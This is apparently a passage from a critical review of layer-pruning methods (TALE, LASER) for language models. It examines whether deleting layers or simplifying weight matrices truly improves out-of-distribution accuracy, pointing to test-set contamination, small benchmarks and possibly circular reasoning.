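| Programming | Code Alpaca (ID) | 55.0 → 51.0 | 81.0 → 78.0 |
| | MMLU mathematics | 43.0 → 45.4 | 41.0 → 44.6 |
| | MMLU high-school computer science | 74.0 → 78.0 | 85.0 → 88.0 |
| | MMLU college computer science | 53.0 → 61.0 | 78.0 → 81.0 |

No deletion improved any in-distribution score, while every out-of-distribution score rose. This held for both models and both subjects, but several details weaken the result.

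The 25,000 training examples for the 8B mathematics model included all 500 problems in its ID test, MATH500, each repeated ten times with its solution. The ID score therefore partly measures memory, and deleting a layer could easily disrupt memorised answers. A fair test of ID performance would use new problems from the same source.

The paper is also inconsistent about the tests for the 120B mathematics model. The text lists MMLU mathematics as the ID test and the whole of MMLU as the OOD test, but the table lists MATH500 as the ID test and MMLU mathematics as the OOD test. The table shows a gain of seven points on MMLU mathematics, which would contradict the paper's main claim if MMLU mathematics was the ID test.

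MMLU mathematics is also an odd choice of OOD test for a model fine-tuned on mathematics. The main shift may be in format, since the fine-tuning data contain written solutions and MMLU is multiple-choice. The 8B model fine-tuned on mathematics scored lower on MMLU mathematics (36.7%) than the one fine-tuned on programming (43.0%), so learning to write solutions may have made it worse at answering multiple-choice questions. If so, deleting layers could have undone some of that harm. Scores for Llama 3.1 8B without the fine-tuning would show how much harm the fine-tuning did.

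The computer science results are the least reliable because MMLU has only 100 test questions for each of the two subjects. This gives a margin of error of up to ten points. A hundred questions are also too few for a stable choice of layers, let alone for setting some aside as a separate test.

### Layers that distort unfamiliar inputs

Sharma and colleagues explain the gains through the geometry of a model's internal representations. They describe the representations at layer ℓ with a few statistics, S_ℓ, such as their average length (the norm) and the typical distance between the representations of different words. The mismatch between OOD and ID inputs at that layer is

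D_ℓ = d(S_ℓ(OOD), S_ℓ(ID))

where d measures the difference between two sets of statistics. Their hypothesis is that later layers work best when the statistics match those of ID inputs. A layer that increases D_ℓ on OOD inputs therefore does harm, and deleting it helps.

The same layer can be harmless on ID inputs. For example, a layer might turn the representation (x₁, x₂) into (1.1x₁, 8x₂), where x₂ is always 0 for ID inputs. The layer lengthens every ID representation by 10% but makes the unfamiliar representation (0, 1) eight times as long.

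The measurements are broadly consistent with this explanation. In the 8B mathematics model, distances between words were similar for MATH500 and MMLU up to about layer 14, then larger for MMLU. Deleting five layers brought the MMLU distances closer to those for MATH500.

However, the clearest example of a distorting layer doesn't support the explanation. Layer 3 typically made representations 8.5 times as long on MMLU's religion questions and 1.2 times as long on its mathematics questions, yet TALE did not delete it. TALE did delete layer 25, which lengthened representations on the religion questions by only about 9%. Small distortions may add up over several layers, but if so, the largest distortions aren't a good guide to which layers do harm.

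### Is the geometry the cause?

A change in geometry could also be a side effect of whatever makes the pruned model more accurate. Sharma and colleagues tried to rule this out with three more experiments.

The first experiment reversed the shift in the regression task. A model trained on coefficients between 1 and 2 was tested on coefficients between −1 and 1. Pruning increased the distances between representations, again moving them towards the in-distribution values. Pruning therefore doesn't help merely by making representations smaller. However, TALE deleted nine of the 12 layers, so the pruned model was a very different network. The experiment also changed the geometry only by removing layers, so it can't show that the geometry caused the gain.

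In the second experiment, they weakened a layer gradually instead of deleting it. The running total after the layer became

h_new = h + α · Δ(h)

where h is the total before the layer, Δ(h) is what the layer adds, and α runs from 1 (the ordinary model) to 0 (no layer).

| α | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 36.7 | 37.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 38.9 |

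Accuracy mostly rose as the layer's contribution shrank, so the gain doesn't depend on removing the layer completely. But TALE had selected this layer because deleting it improved accuracy, and most explanations would predict a gradual change between keeping the layer and deleting it. For example, if the layer was adding misleading information about the answer, halving its contribution would also halve the misleading part.

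In the third experiment, the researchers kept layer 23 but corrected its output. They approximated the layer's effect as multiplication by a matrix W, then multiplied the layer's output by the inverse, W⁻¹. Accuracy on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions was 36.0% for the full model, 37.8% without the layer and 37.5% with the correction. Replacing the correction with random rotations lowered accuracy to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

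This is weak evidence for the geometric explanation. An approximate inverse undoes the layer's effect, so it should give nearly the same result as deleting the layer, regardless of why deletion helps. The test also has only 270 questions, so the gain of 1.8 points is about five more correct answers.

The random rotations show a limit of the explanation. A rotation leaves all lengths and distances unchanged, yet accuracy collapsed, so the right norms and distances are not enough to produce a correct answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of representations can share these statistics and still differ in ways that matter for the task.

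A stronger experiment would choose layers by the mismatch D_ℓ alone and then check whether accuracy rises. Naim and colleagues tried a different label-free criterion, the similarity between representations. Using it, TALE deleted two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 79.5% to 58.5%. This result doesn't count against the geometric explanation, because the criterion doesn't compare OOD inputs with ID ones, but it shows how much TALE's success depends on labelled examples.

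### Generalisation or adaptation?

The main objection to the robustness claim is that TALE uses hundreds of labelled examples from the shifted task to choose which layers to remove. This adapts the model to the new distribution, even though the remaining weights are unchanged. A model that generalises well would perform well there without such data.

The gain should therefore be compared with what a developer could achieve by using labelled examples in other ways. Naim and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison. The prompts in the fourth column contain five worked examples, or eight for GSM8K.

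| Test | Original | TALE | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then TALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 53.83 | 56.67 | 57.01 | 85.00 | 86.74 |
| MMLU | 54.87 | 59.90 | 59.20 | 63.62 | 64.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.20 | 75.30 | 73.30 | 81.88 | 83.40 |
| GSM8K, harder problems | 15.07 | 37.08 | 60.67 | 42.70 | 50.86 |

Fine-tuning did better than TALE on all four tests, although it may have used more labelled data. Putting a few examples in the prompt worked about as well as TALE on three tests and much better on GSM8K. When the prompt included the eight GSM8K examples, TALE could not improve the model further. Unlike the other methods, TALE makes the model faster by removing layers.

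Removing layers chosen for one task doesn't reliably help on similar tasks. Naim and colleagues deleted four layers that TALE had selected for removal on at least three quarters of a group of common-sense tasks. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 64.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 54.2% to 50.6% on Winogrande, while it rose by less than a point on ARC-Easy. The test was harsh because the four layers came from versions of the model that TALE had pruned as far as possible without losing accuracy. Still, a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect could easily delete the wrong layers.

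The regression task gives a more hopeful result. TALE removed the same four layers for every range from (−5, 5) to (−10, 10), so labelled data from one of these shifts would have been enough to choose the layers for the others, although the shifts differ only in degree.

Some newer methods learn to choose layers for each input. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) trained a small network on mathematics problems to predict which layers a model should skip, run or repeat. With Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, this also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which covers many other subjects. *Dr.LLM* (2025) likewise trained on science and mathematics questions and tested on other benchmarks. These tests are better evidence of generalisation because the methods choose layers without using labels from the new task. However, repeating layers gives the model extra computation, so the gains don't show that removing layers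 helps.

These methods may also be hard to reproduce exactly. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) retrained both for comparison and had to work around three problems in Dr.LLM's published code, including a fixed limit of 28 layers, which is too few for the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

### Shifted relative to which data?

The claim that TALE helps only on OOD data also depends on which training data counts as in-distribution. In the regression task, the training range is the only option. The fine-tuned language models, however, were also pretrained, almost certainly on data that included multiple-choice questions and text like BoolQ's Wikipedia passages. A test can therefore be OOD relative to the fine-tuning set but familiar from pretraining. On such tests, the gain might come from recovering a skill that fine-tuning had hidden, which is useful but different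 from handling something new.

TALE also improved Llama 3.1 8B on most standard benchmarks before additional fine-tuning. To fit these gains into their account, Sharma and colleagues have to assume that ordinary benchmarks are OOD for an ordinary model. They mention that most benchmarks don't behave like ID data, based on how pruning changes the distances between representations. This reasoning risks being circular, since if researchers infer that a test is OOD because pruning helps on it, no result could contradict the claim that pruning helps only on OOD tests.

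The last two columns of the table above more directly challenge the claim that removing layers has no benefit on ID data. A model fine-tuned on a task should treat that task as ID, yet TALE still raised all four scores. The largest gain was eight points, on GSM8K, but most of the published scores on this test are multiples of 1/89, so it probably had only 89 problems, which would make the margin of error about ten points. The other three gains are less than two points each. These results don't refute the claim, but they make it look too strong for language models.

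Naim and colleagues had also trained a small model from scratch on linear functions and found that some layers made its predictions worse. This may be compatible with the later regression result, in which every layer was useful on in-distribution data, because the earlier finding came from reading predictions off intermediate layers. A layer that makes an intermediate prediction worse may still prepare for a later step.

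### Simplifying weight matrices instead of deleting layers

An older method, LASER, supports the broader idea that removing part of a model can help. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, simplified individual weight matrices. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple components,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the u's and v's are vectors of length 1 and the σ's are their strengths, from largest to smallest. LASER keeps only the strongest components. The number it keeps is the new matrix's rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, keeping 1% of the maximum rank leaves 40 components.

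LASER uses a fifth of the labelled data to find the matrix type, layer and rank that give the best accuracy, and the researchers tested the result on the rest. The same objection therefore applies to it as to TALE. The gains varied widely. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 24.0% for GPT-J but only from 35.6% to 37.6% for Llama 2 7B. On HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts, GPT-J did not improve. The best results came from simplifying the MLP matrices in later layers, while the same change in early layers made results worse.

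GPT-J's pretraining corpus, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how many documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The largest gains were on facts that appear rarely. These facts are not strictly OOD, since they are in the corpus, but the result contradicts the simple prediction that compression removes rare knowledge first. GPT-J had apparently stored some rare facts that it could not normally produce.

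The removed components seem to have interfered with correct answers. On many questions that only the simplified model got right, the original had answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the weak components instead, the model gave common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that strong and weak components favour different answers, and that the conflict produces a common word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a related explanation, in which MLP layers learn which words commonly follow others, and weakening them lets the model use information from the prompt.

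LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse on familiar text, raising its perplexity on the Pile from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. The trade-off was much larger in the regression task, where pruning improved results on shifted inputs but worsened them on ID inputs. The LASER paper attributes its gains to removing wrong answers, while the TAPIOCA paper attributes its own to correcting distances between representations. Neither paper tests the other's explanation on the same model.

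*Compress to Impress* (2025), a paper by other researchers, used LASER as a baseline on GPT-J and RoBERTa and introduced a faster version that selects matrices with only 100 examples. No independent team seems to have repeated the TAPIOCA experiments. A useful replication would keep the in-distribution test set out of the training data, choose which layers to remove using one shifted task, and measure accuracy on another. It would also test the model from before fine-tuning, to distinguish new robustness from skill that fine-tuning had weakened and layer removal restored.
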